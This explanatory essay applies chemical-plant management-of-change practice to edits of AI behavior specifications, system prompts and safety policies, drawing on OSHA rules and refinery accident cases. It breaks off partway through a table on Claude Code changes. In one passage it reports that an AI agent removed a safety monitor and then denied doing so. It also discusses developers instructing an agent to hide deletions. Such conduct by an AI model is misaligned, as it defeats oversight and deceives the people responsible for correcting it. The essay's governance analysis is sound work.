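# Management of change for AI model specifications, system prompts and safety policies

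## What management of change is, and what AI companies revise

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure for reviewing, authorizing and recording a change to a hazardous process before anyone makes it. Chemical plants and oil refineries use it, and US federal rules require it at any site that holds more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances. Engineers check a plant when they design it, but the plant then runs for decades, and people keep altering it by fitting a different valve, running a reactor hotter or shortening a startup checklist. Any of these changes can undo something the designers relied on, often without the knowledge of the person making it.

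AI companies guide their models and staff with written documents, which they revise often. How well the chemical industry's management of change suits these revisions depends on how each document takes effect.

### Process safety

Management of change (MOC) is one part of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle dangerous substances. Process safety is separate from ordinary workplace safety, though outsiders tend to confuse the two. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2008) explained the difference to plant workers with an example from Andrew Hopkins, a professor at the Australian National University. Airlines try to stop baggage handlers from straining their backs, but no airline believes this will make its aircraft less likely to crash. In a plant, a fall or a cut usually hurts one worker, while a process accident can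 kill many people, including some who live nearby. So a manager may learn very little about the chance of an explosion from a low injury rate.

The practice is much older than the regulation. AIChE's *Process Safety FAQs* trace it to the du Pont gunpowder works on the Brandywine River in the early 19th century, where the owner had the works built and run under specific safety conditions because even a small incident could kill. The industry organized itself much later, when AIChE founded its Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985 after the disaster at Bhopal in India.

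### Why OSHA adopted the rule

The Bhopal accident of 1984 released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, and killed more than 2,000 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, then investigated American producers and users of the chemical. It found that its own rules dealt mostly with routine, daily exposure and did little to prevent a single large release. OSHA describes this history in the notice announcing its final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992).

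A chemical release at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people in August 1985 and led OSHA to begin a program of special inspections. The inspectors' report recommended rules about how a company manages its plant as a whole. It argued against "specification standards", which dictate particular equipment, because they tend to lock in existing technology. That recommendation explains why the MOC rule lists questions an employer must settle but leaves the answers to the employer.

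Accidents continued while OSHA worked on a process safety standard. An explosion at a Phillips 66 complex in Houston killed 24 people in October 1989, by OSHA's count, and one at an Arco plant killed 17 in July 1990. OSHA published its proposal that month. The Clean Air Act Amendments, which became law that November, required OSHA to issue the standard and listed its minimum contents, including written procedures to manage change. The rule took effect on May 26, 1992.

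OSHA called management of change one of the most important parts of a process safety program because many of the incidents it had reviewed "resulted from some type of change to the process". It named one, the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, but didn't say how many there were. Its claim that changes cause accidents doesn't show that paperwork prevents them, but it is still a good reason to examine changes closely.

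Two details of the drafting matter for AI. The proposed rule covered changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities. Air Products and Chemicals, a gas company, objected that a modified operating procedure deserved the same scrutiny as modified piping, and OSHA added the word "procedures". Without that word, the rule would be a poor model for anyone whose changes are to written text. Some companies also wanted the rule to require informing and training only the workers who operate the process. OSHA refused, reasoning that maintenance and contract workers who had not heard of a change might cause an accident by doing their jobs as they always had.

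### What the rule requires

The MOC requirement is paragraph (l) of OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (Code of Federal Regulations, 29 CFR 1910.119). The standard has 14 elements, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements*. It applies above threshold quantities, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate, or 10,000 pounds of flammable gases and most flammable liquids. Connected vessels count as one process, so an employer cannot avoid the standard by spreading a chemical across linked tanks.

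The employer must have written procedures to manage every change to a covered process's chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and every change to facilities that affects the process. The only exemption is a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification. Under these procedures, the employer must address five matters before making a change.

*Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, OSHA's advice to employers, briefly mentions a maintenance department that replaces a steel valve with a brass one. Suppose the valve is on a line that carries ammonia.

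1. The technical basis for the change. Maintenance has to explain why it wants brass, and an engineer has to show that brass suits the fluid, the pressure and the temperature.
2. The impact on safety and health. Ammonia attacks brass and can crack it, so the new valve could leak a toxic gas. A competent review rejects brass here. Say the plant settles on a different steel instead.
3. Modifications to operating procedures. The new valve may open in a different number of turns, or need inspection more often, and the written instructions have to match.
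4. The necessary time period. The valve may be permanent, or it may be a stopgap until the right part arrives. OSHA advises a time limit on temporary changes because, without one, they tend to become permanent.
5. Authorization requirements. The procedures must settle whose approval the change needs. The rule names no job title.

Paragraph (l) sets no standard for the quality or depth of the analysis, so an employer could address all five matters badly and still have a completed form. The nonbinding advice is more concrete. For a minor, well-understood change, OSHA suggests that a checklist may be enough if an authorized person reviews the checklist and tells the others affected by the change. A complex or significant design change may call for a formal hazard evaluation, with approvals from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

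After approval, the employer must inform and train the affected workers before the process, or the altered part of it, starts up. The employer must also update the operating procedures and the "process safety information" if the change makes either out of date. Process safety information is the plant's written record of its chemicals, technology and equipment. It includes the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and an evaluation of what happens outside those limits. Reviewers judge the next change against this record, so if it is out of date, their review won't reflect the plant as it is.

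A change big enough to alter the process safety information also triggers a pre-startup safety review under paragraph (i). Before any hazardous chemical enters the process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design specification, that operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate, that the MOC requirements have been met, and that every operator has finished training. The review checks what the builders installed, while MOC approval is a judgment about the plan.

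The rule can also apply to software and staffing. OSHA's advice lists "computer program revisions" among the equipment changes that need MOC, so edits to the software that runs a plant already need it. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum under which some mergers, reorganizations and budget cuts need an MOC review because they may affect a hazardous process.

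The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.75. Congress made OSHA responsible for protecting workers and the EPA for protecting the surrounding community. In its guidance to plant owners, *Prevention Program (Program 3)*, the EPA explains that it used OSHA's language verbatim whenever it could. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the same five matters in the same order. It replaces "facilities" with "stationary sources" and changes little else.

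The two agencies protect different people, which can still change the outcome of a review. EPA warns that venting a toxic vapor outdoors may save the workers but poison the neighbors. EPA also tells owners that when any one element of their program changes, they must review the others. The wider EPA program is under revision. EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page lists a proposal of February 24, 2026, to cut burdens the agency considers duplicative and unnecessary, with comments open until May 11.

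### The three kinds of text, and how each takes effect

An AI company's closest equivalents to operating procedures and design documents are its behavior specifications, system prompts and safety policies. They differ in what has to happen before an edit takes effect.

A behavior specification is a document stating how a model should behave. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024, and explained how it works in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Spec contains hard rules that neither users nor developers building on the model can override, and defaults that they can change. A "chain of command" ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users so that the model can resolve conflicts between them. Short examples each show a compliant and a violating answer to the same difficult request.

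Editing the Spec does not by itself change a model. OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and writes it mainly for people (employees, developers, users and policymakers). Staff train models toward the behavior it describes, using different techniques for different parts, and then run evaluations (evals), which are fixed sets of test tasks that measure how a model behaves. Users see the effect of an edit only after this work, which can lag behind the text.

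Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude plays a more direct part in training. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) notes that Anthropic names Claude as the primary audience of the 84-page document. Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic data (training text written by a model) and to rank candidate responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, Bloomberg, 2026). Changing a sentence in the constitution can therefore affect which examples the model learns from and which of its answers training rewards.

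The text of the constitution does end up inside the model, as a user named Richard Weiss showed before Anthropic published it. He got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that appeared nowhere in its prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was part of the training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes this and reports that the official version is over 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for the same model.

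A system prompt is a set of instructions from the operator that software places before the conversation each time the model produces a reply. Editing it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so any edit, including a mistaken one, takes effect on the next request. Everyone on the product gets the new version at about the same time unless the company holds it back from some users. In a plant, this would be closer to turning a valve on a running line, whereas revising a specification is closer to redrawing the blueprints.

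Safety policies are a company's written rules for its own conduct on AI risk, including the thresholds that require safeguards, and its rules for permitted use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of the first kind. It covers risks from the most advanced capabilities and the safeguards OpenAI requires as those risks rise. OpenAI's usage policies are an example of the second kind, and set expectations for how people use ChatGPT and the company's programming interface. Employees can apply both kinds of rules without changing a model, by delaying the release of a model that has crossed a threshold or by enforcing a usage rule. An edit to a threshold can therefore loosen the limits on what the company may release next year without changing any model's output today, and a test of model behavior would not catch it.

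The three kinds also affect one another. OpenAI lists changes in its behavior and safety policies among the regular causes of Model Spec updates, and the Spec limits what OpenAI may put in system prompts. In its own products, the company commits never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. The EPA's advice to review the other elements whenever one changes applies here with little adaptation. A team that edits a system prompt and checks only that prompt may miss a conflict with the specification the model was trained on.

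### Which duties have a counterpart

The table pairs each duty in the OSHA rule with the nearest practice that OpenAI describes for its Model Spec. OpenAI wrote its account to explain the Spec and had no reason to list every internal control, so "None described" means that the account mentions no such practice. The company may well have one that it has not published.

| Duty in the OSHA rule | Nearest AI counterpart | Match |
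|---|---|---|
| Keep written procedures for managing changes | Any employee can comment on the Spec or propose an edit; OpenAI describes the process in outline | Partial |
| Address the technical basis | Recurring grounds for edits: public feedback, failures in testing, policy changes, new products | Partial |
| Address the impact on safety and health | Evals of model behavior, including targeted safety tests; these do not reach safety policies | Partial: OpenAI does not say whether an edit depends on passing them |
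| Address modifications to operating procedures | Revising the Spec when a higher-level policy changes | Partial |
| Address the time period | An expiry date for a temporary edit | None described |
| Address authorization | Approval of final updates by people from several departments | Close |
| Inform and train affected workers before startup | Publication of the Spec, which informs staff and developers | Informing: partial. Training staff: none described |
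| Update process safety information | A public, revised Spec, and evals that track where behavior departs from it | Partial |
| Update operating procedures | Revising system prompts and staff guidance to match a new rule | None described |
| Review safety before startup | A final check of the exact text and model about to go live | None described |

Authorization has the closest match, as expected, since any large company has people who approve changes. The empty cells mostly concern timing, namely when a temporary edit ends and what must be true at launch. These questions are the easiest for a company to skip when an edit takes only a minute.

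In the row on training workers, the trainee is partly the model, because the model carries out much of the text in an AI product, as a person carries out a procedure in a plant. Training and evals together therefore resemble what OSHA asks of an employer who trains an operator, which is to ascertain that the operator understood and to record how the employer verified this. But people depend on the text too. Support staff answer complaints about the model's behavior, and outside developers build products that assume it. Like the contract workers in OSHA's argument, they can do harm by working as before after a change.

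### Calculation and measurement

The two settings differ most in the second of the five matters, the impact on safety. An engineer can often work out the effect of a change before anyone makes it. For example, a relief valve opens to release gas when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. The plant must document the valve's design basis, which according to EPA means the overpressure scenarios the designers considered, the one that produces the largest load, and the assumptions behind the calculations. Industry codes supply equations for sizing the valve. For a gas at a given pressure and temperature, the opening the valve needs is proportional to the flow it must release. If a proposed increase in production would raise the worst-case flow by 20 percent and the valve has only 10 percent to spare, engineers can calculate that the valve would be too small and reject the proposal before anyone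 is hurt.

No equation of this kind predicts a model's behavior from a sentence. According to OpenAI, even careful training can miss its target, because it can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the Spec. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a situation unlike those it trained on. Changing a system prompt requires no training, but its author still can't derive how one added line will affect the millions of replies that follow, so someone has to run the model to find out.

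Chemical plants cannot calculate every effect of a change either. OSHA concedes that a process hazard analysis, the structured search for what could go wrong, depends on good judgment and on the team's assumptions. No formula predicts how a tired operator will read a reworded instruction. When the chemical industry changes procedures rather than pipes, it is in roughly the same position as an AI company, so it trains people and checks that they understood.

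AI companies also have one advantage over a plant, which cannot safely test an explosion. They can run a copy of the model with the new text on thousands of test requests before any user sees it, and a bad answer in a test harms nobody. But the tests cover only a sample of possible requests, while the valve calculation covers every flow up to a stated load, provided its assumptions hold. In its test suite for the Spec, OpenAI tries to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of representative examples, and it acknowledges that real use contains a long tail of cases that appear only at scale. A clean result before launch is therefore evidence about the requests the company tested, and it has to keep measuring after the change goes live.

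## Which edits count as a change

A full review before every edit to a prompt would be slow enough that people would look for ways around it. In a plant, the exemption for a replacement in kind lets a maintenance crew swap a worn part without a review. If some edits to text also qualify, an AI company can save its reviews for the edits that matter instead of reviewing every corrected comma.

### Replacement in kind

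OSHA defines a replacement in kind as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". The crew therefore compares the new part with the written specification rather than with the old part. A gasket from a different maker qualifies if it has the specified material, thickness and pressure rating. A gasket made of a better material doesn't qualify until someone reviews it and amends the specification. A plant without an up-to-date specification can't use the exemption for replacements in kind.

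People easily confuse replacements in kind with several other situations. Suppose a reactor has written limits of 140 to 160 °C. An operator who raises the temperature from 145 to 155 is working within safe operating limits and needs no review, because someone has already evaluated the whole range. Engineers who want to run at 170 from now on are proposing a change. If they want 170 for one night only, they need a variance, which is a planned, time-limited departure from the normal procedure. If the temperature drifts to 170 without anyone deciding to raise it, that is a deviation. The standard requires operating procedures to state the consequences of a deviation and the steps that correct it.

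The exemption can let a hazardous change through if the specification omits a property that matters. In 1998 the CONDEA Vista detergent plant in Baltimore stopped adding a catalyst, aluminum chloride, directly to a reactor and instead added powdered aluminum, which formed the same catalyst inside the vessel. Under a specification that named only the catalyst, the two methods would have counted as equivalent. But the aluminum was denser than aluminum chloride, and staff at first added too much of it, so it settled to the bottom and plugged the outlet. About three months after the switch, an attempt to clear the plug ended in an explosion that injured four people. The case comes from *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate.

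### The Equilon fire

Six people died in the bulletin's other case, which began without anyone altering equipment. The Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, ran a delayed coker, a unit that turns heavy, tar-like oil into lighter products such as gasoline and leaves behind coke, a coal-like solid. The oil goes into drums several stories high. When one drum is full, operators divert the oil to an empty one. They cool the full drum with steam, which opens passages through the tar, and then with water. Finally, they open the drum at the top and bottom and cut out the coke.

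On November 24, 1998, a storm cut the refinery's power and stopped its steam. One drum had been filling for about an hour and was roughly 7 percent full. Power came back after two hours, but steam took another ten hours, and by then the oil in the pipe leading to the drum had begun to solidify. The operators could not get steam in by the normal route, so they could not cool the drum as usual.

Something similar had happened in 1996. Staff had cooled a partly filled drum with water, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for partly filled drums, but nobody finished writing them. So in 1998 the process supervisor had only the memory of that incident to guide him. He told the night shift not to add water and to let the drum stand.

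The next morning he met the operators to decide how to empty the drum. No engineer attended. The exposed part of the bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the drum's outer wall read about 230 °F, compared with 800 °F for a typical full drum. One operator suggested adding 100 barrels of water, but the supervisor was wary because of 1996. The group concluded that the drum was not very hot inside and that they could open it safely after injecting some steam through a hose, though probably little steam got in. The danger they had in mind was toxic vapor, so they kept the number of people small and had the workers who unbolted the drum wear breathing apparatus.

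About 37 hours after the power failure, the operator lowered the bottom head of the drum. Hot petroleum vapor rushed out and burst into flames. The supervisor, an operator and four contract workers died.

The sensors had not measured the temperature of the drum's core. The material next to the wall had cooled and insulated the core, where heat kept breaking down the oil into a pocket of hot, pressurized vapor and liquid. CSB notes that heat transfer calculations would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, rather than two days.

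The people at the meeting were solving a practical problem and had no reason, under the refinery's practice, to treat their solution as a change, even though it was a new procedure for a condition the plant had no procedure for. CSB concluded that an MOC policy has to cover abnormal situations and departures from standard conditions as well as new equipment. To help field staff recognize serious departures, it recommended writing operating procedures with well-defined limits for common tasks and training people to call for a review when a limit is crossed. Management then has to bring together people with the right expertise. At Equilon, the limit could have been "do not open a drum that stopped filling early until an engineer has calculated its core temperature."

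The CSB says a team with operating, safety and engineering experience could have avoided the fire. The CSB made this judgment in hindsight, but it is plausible because there was no emergency, and the drum could have stood for weeks while someone did the calculation.

An AI company could write similar limits for a system prompt. For a customer service assistant, it might let any member of the support team update opening hours or a product name, but require a review for any edit that adds, removes or rewords an instruction. It could also set limits on measurements, so that someone calls for a review if replies double in length overnight or the model starts refusing three times as many requests, even if nobody has edited the prompt. Without such limits, employees have to decide for themselves whether something is odd enough to report, as the group at Equilon did.

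### Small edits and large effects

The argument that no edit to a prompt is a replacement in kind rests on the lack of a specification. A gasket's specification lists the properties that matter, and a crew can check each one. Without such a list, the only way to match a prompt exactly is to repeat it word for word. On this view, any rewording counts as a change, since the model responds to the wording and nobody can say in advance which words will affect its behavior.

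A good deal of experimental evidence supports this. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing and separators, moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. That model is small and old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models, but *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025) found effects in stronger ones. It tested four models on messages from patients, varying things with no medical content, such as typing errors, extra white space and how dramatic the language was. The models became about 7 to 9 percent more likely to recommend that patients look after themselves at home. These variations were in the user's text rather than the operator's, but both are input to the model.

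Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, in *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), put 198 graduate-level science questions to two OpenAI models 100 times each, with slightly different wordings, such as a polite request and an order. The wording sometimes made a large difference on individual questions, in either direction, but the difference mostly disappeared when averaged over the whole set. For a company that tests its prompts, this may be the most worrying of these results, because a reviewer who looks only at the average, and not at individual questions, would conclude that the two wordings perform the same.

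*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and found that rigid scoring was responsible for much of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording. A program that expects the answer "B" marks "the second option" as wrong, so a rewording that changes only how the model phrases its answer looks like a loss of ability. When a language model judged the answers instead, the variation shrank substantially. This weakens the claim that models are wildly unstable, but it is less reassuring about system prompts, because they are often meant to control how the model phrases its answers.

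I would argue against exempting rewordings because, although most probably have little effect, a few have a large one, and the editor can't tell which by reading them. After a bad update in 2025, OpenAI similarly concluded that no launch is small.

### Testing for equivalence

A company can test whether two wordings of a prompt are equivalent. It first writes down what the prompt is supposed to achieve, which supplies the missing specification. Then it runs the old and new versions on the same requests and compares the results. If they match closely enough, the new wording satisfies the specification and is what OSHA calls a replacement in kind.

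A company could test whether a rewording changes a model's behavior by running the same prompts before and after the edit. OpenAI already has some of the tools for this. To measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, it wrote test prompts for each area of the document, and gave each prompt a short rubric for what counts as compliance. For one prompt, the ideal response is a single haiku and anything else fails. A grader model decides whether each answer complies, and at least one researcher reviewed every prompt by hand. The grader relies on the Spec as well as the rubric, so if the edit is to the Spec itself, the company would have to grade both sets of answers against the old text. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the new grading standard rather than from the model's behavior.

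Finding no significant difference between two versions is weak evidence that they are equivalent, because a small enough test almost never detects a difference. The company first has to choose a margin, the largest difference it would tolerate, and then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. For example, a prompt might produce a bad answer to 2 percent of test requests, and the company might accept a shift of half a percentage point either way. Even if the new version also scores exactly 2 percent, the company needs about 6,000 requests per version before the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference fits inside that margin. With 1,000 requests per version, the interval extends about 1.2 points either way, which is too wide to show equivalence.

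Rare failures are even harder to detect. If 3,000 test requests produce no bad answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a product that handles a million such requests a day would give about 1,000 bad answers daily.

So the exemption still applies to text, but in a reduced form. A crew can check a gasket's label in a minute, but an editor has to run a test, which is a large part of what a review would involve. The exemption therefore saves the company only the meeting. An edit is exempt without a test only if the model receives exactly the same characters as before, for example when someone moves the prompt to another file or corrects a comment that the software strips out. Filling in today's date is also safe, but it counts as operation within limits, because whoever approved the prompt also approved a date that varies.

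Behavior specifications have more text that might qualify for an exemption, since parts of them are written only for people. The Model Spec of October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), since revised, puts commentary that does not instruct the model in separate blocks. But OpenAI says the overview is mainly for human readers "but also provides useful context for the model", so an editor should find out which passages are used in training before exempting edits to any of them, even typo corrections.

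An edit's label doesn't determine whether it counts as a change either. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's release notes, lists an August 18, 2026 update that included a few "small changes and copy edits" and removed outdated guidance written for models that did not yet reason before answering. "Copy edit" describes the editor's intent, and "outdated" is a claim about current models that someone could test by running them without the guidance.

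### An unchanged prompt on a new model

The reverse case, in which the model changes but the text stays the same, is easier to miss because comparing the two versions of the text shows no difference. Developers write a prompt to suit the habits of a particular model. If a developer told the old model three times to be brief because it rambled, the new one may respond to the repetition by giving answers too short to be useful.

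OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the models that the company is withdrawing from its API, with a recommended replacement for each. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. Previews may get much less. The notice gives developers time to test, but the recommended replacement is not equivalent to the old model. OpenAI recommends it for general use and has not checked it against the specification of any one developer's product.

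A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, to give fewer overly long answers and use fewer bullet points, according to Releasebot. On October 29 it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for ChatGPT users on the free and Go plans. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the existing version, but ChatGPT would switch them to the new one as a fallback when they reached their message limit. A subscriber could therefore get two different styles on the same day without changing their saved instructions.

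OSHA's standard sensibly requires employers to review operating procedures as often as necessary to keep them in line with changes in chemicals, technology and equipment, so a new chemical is reason enough to review a procedure that nobody has edited. Under the same rule, every new model version would count as a change to each prompt that runs on it. A company with hundreds of prompts would want a standing set of tests to run on all of them at once.

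### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same difficulty with products that change often. In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device normally needs another review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the changed device. Software that learns from data would need a new submission for many of its updates. In 2022 Congress gave FDA authority to accept predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

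A plan has three parts. In the description of modifications, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make in enough detail for FDA to judge them. The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, and includes the criteria each version must meet. If a version fails the criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination.

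FDA has used the example of software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. A plan might allow retraining that reduces false alarms as long as the software still catches as many real emergencies. Suppose the retrained version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan doesn't cover the new claim, even if the predictions are accurate, because nobody has reviewed how hospitals would use them.

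An FDA plan resembles the chemical industry's safe operating limits, such as the temperature range in which a process may run, but it also sets the test that each change must pass. For a system prompt, a plan could let the product team adjust instructions on tone and length, provided that results on a named set of safety evals stay within a stated margin. It could exclude any instruction about self-harm, minors or the use of tools. The plan itself would need the full review, but each edit made under it would need only to pass its tests.

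This approach would have two weaknesses at an AI company. First, small losses add up. Ten edits that each lower safety performance by half a point, all within the margin, would together lower it by five points. The company should therefore compare each version with the one the reviewers originally approved, as well as with the previous one. Second, an AI company that writes and approves its own plan can set the range as wide as it likes, whereas FDA is an outside body with the power to refuse.

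### The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. Faithfulness to what people intend comes first, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's own agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision added some sections, removed others, adjusted some defaults and moved a lot of text. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worked from a line-by-line comparison and found many small edits, most of which he considers improvements. A revision this large can't have a single classification, so a reviewer would have to split it up and classify each part.

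The most widespread rewording in the Spec replaces "the assistant" with "GPT" as the name for the model. A human reader would see little difference, since the 2025 version treated "model" and "assistant" as approximately synonymous. But "assistant" was also the defined label for the model's own messages, which carried no authority in the chain of command, so the editors had to make sure that every definition still worked. OpenAI says in its release note that the new name reflects the model's broader range of uses, which suggests that the company wanted more than a synonym. I would give this change only a light review, which would consist of checking the definitions and running the existing evals on any model trained with the new text.

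Other rewordings can matter even when no rule changes, because people and models both use the explanation of the rules to decide cases that the rules don't cover. Mowshowitz reports that the revised text, when it explains what root-level rules are for, puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. He dislikes this, though he finds the hierarchy itself fundamentally the same.

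Removing sections is plainly a change. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but kept stronger defaults such as approaching questions objectively. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had justified such defaults by saying that working out the answers from general principles on the fly was impractical for the model and made its behavior less predictable. OpenAI may now believe that its models no longer have this problem, which would be a good technical reason for the change and one it could test.

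The label "style" also covered cuts to "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which had been whole sections, though Mowshowitz says OpenAI did not remove them entirely. He objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style, and he would have liked to see both promoted. Even an MOC reviewer who disagrees with him about those sections should distrust a category that makes a deletion sound cosmetic.

The third edit is one line in the Spec's changelog: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." Under that section, the model was supposed to avoid unintended effects, especially irreversible ones such as deleting files, and to prefer steps it could reverse. In 2025 the section was at root level, so users, developers and even OpenAI's own system messages could not override it. A user-level principle is a default that users and developers can explicitly switch off. OpenAI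 lowered the section's authority in the same revision that expanded its guidance on side effects.

Mowshowitz calls this a demotion and says it makes him sad. He also reports the opposing view, from Anthropic's Claude model Opus, that the move is not a functional change, given what users could already do. He doesn't develop either view, but the 2025 text supports the opposing one. The rule applied "within the defined scope of autonomy", which users helped to set, including by saying which side effects they would accept. A user could already ask for old emails to be deleted without a backup.

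I think the opposing view is right about most requests from users but too hasty about developers and third parties. Developers can also override user-level defaults. If a developer tells an agent to skip backups and never mention what it deleted, that instruction now prevails unless another rule forbids it, whereas under the old text it conflicted with a root rule. The old section also asked the model to limit disruption to people other than the user, who are not in the conversation to object. One part of that section remains at root level and requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if it seems to be in a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the revision, OpenAI said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

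Changing a section's authority level counts as a change whoever is right. The level is a stated property of every section, like the pressure rating of a gasket, so a section with a different level does not meet the old specification. A review might find no functional change, but that can't be the reason for skipping the review. The check would take an afternoon. Reviewers would give models trained on each version a set of tasks in which a developer tells the agent to ignore side effects, and count how often each model complies.

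## What a review must establish before a change goes live

Once an edit counts as a change, someone has to work out what it will do before it goes live. Two of the five matters in OSHA's rule concern this. The technical basis is the reason and evidence for expecting the change to work. The impact on safety and health covers whatever else the change might do. Finding that out may take a hazard review, in which people with different expertise search in a structured way for what could go wrong. A change can have a sound technical basis and still be dangerous, as when a new solvent cleans a tank well but corrodes its seals.

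When a plant analyzes the hazards of a whole process, OSHA accepts several methods, from a checklist to a fault tree, which works backward from an accident to the failures that could produce it. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, including someone with experience of that particular process and someone who knows the method. It must consider earlier incidents, human factors, and what happens if the safeguards fail. OSHA doesn't require all this for a single change. An AI company that borrowed the staffing rule for its larger prompt edits would have the author review each edit with an engineer who runs evals and someone who reads user complaints.

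### The explosion at CONDEA Vista

In October 1998, staff at the CONDEA Vista plant tested their plan for dissolving the sludge that had plugged the reactor. Operators had first tried high-pressure nitrogen, then flushed the vessel with oil for several hours, but neither worked. They drew off the excess liquid through a side nozzle, took a sample of the sludge, and the next morning asked a plant chemist how to dissolve it.

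The chemist first mixed fresh aluminum powder with water and saw no reaction. The sludge reacted with water, giving off heat and a white, acidic gas, but he still judged water a suitable solvent. An engineer estimated how much solid the reactor held and how much energy it could release. Together they recommended eight parts water to one part solid, added as fast as possible, so that the extra water would absorb the heat. Operators added the water with the agitator running. The temperature reading in the control room rose by 5 to 10 °C and then leveled off, and the chemist and the engineer went home.

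The shift supervisor telephoned the process supervisor, who had not been at the plant that day, and suggested a short burst of steam at the bottom nozzle. The process supervisor agreed. The shift supervisor then wrote the night shift a one-line instruction to use steam to clear the plugging, and talked briefly with his replacement at the handover. The replacement understood that he should use steam until the plug broke up, so he had an operator inject it continuously. Minutes later the steam reacted with the aluminum and aluminum chloride in the sludge, and the reactor exploded. Three people were burned, a fourth injured his back in a fall, and damage came to about $13 million.

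The bench test was a poor model of the reactor. As CSB explains, gas from the sample could escape freely, whereas the reactor was much more closed, even with its vent pipes and relief system. The reactor also held far more reactive material. Flooding it with water could have worked, but only if the water went in quickly and without interruption. The reassuring temperature came from a sensor in a stagnant pipe between the reactor and another vessel, so it didn't show how hot the process was. (Workers at the Equilon refinery made a similar mistake about a temperature reading six weeks later.)

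Nobody appears to have tested the step that caused the explosion. CSB describes tests with water and water-based solutions but none with steam. Aluminum that doesn't react in a beaker of water can react at higher temperatures and form hydrogen. The night shift carried out a different procedure from the one the chemist's work supported. A written procedure stating how long to inject the steam would have prevented the misunderstanding. A technical manager could also have reviewed it, which CSB thinks might have caught the flaws. The plug was not an emergency, so there was time for a review.

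Like other bench tests, an AI company's evals don't fully reproduce live use. They often consist of short conversations, whereas a customer may keep one session open for days and add pages of private instructions. A review form should therefore list the known differences between the test and the live product next to the test result, and explain why each is thought to be harmless. The form should also contain the exact text that will ship. If someone shortens the wording after the test, the prompt that ships is not the one that was tested.

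### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a long run of complaints about the product to three changes. None of the changes affected the API, which gives developers direct access to the models.

| Change | Live | Reversed or fixed | Days | Checks it had passed |
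|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | March 4 | April 7 | 34 | Internal evals and testing |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, use by staff |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | Weeks of internal testing with no regression |

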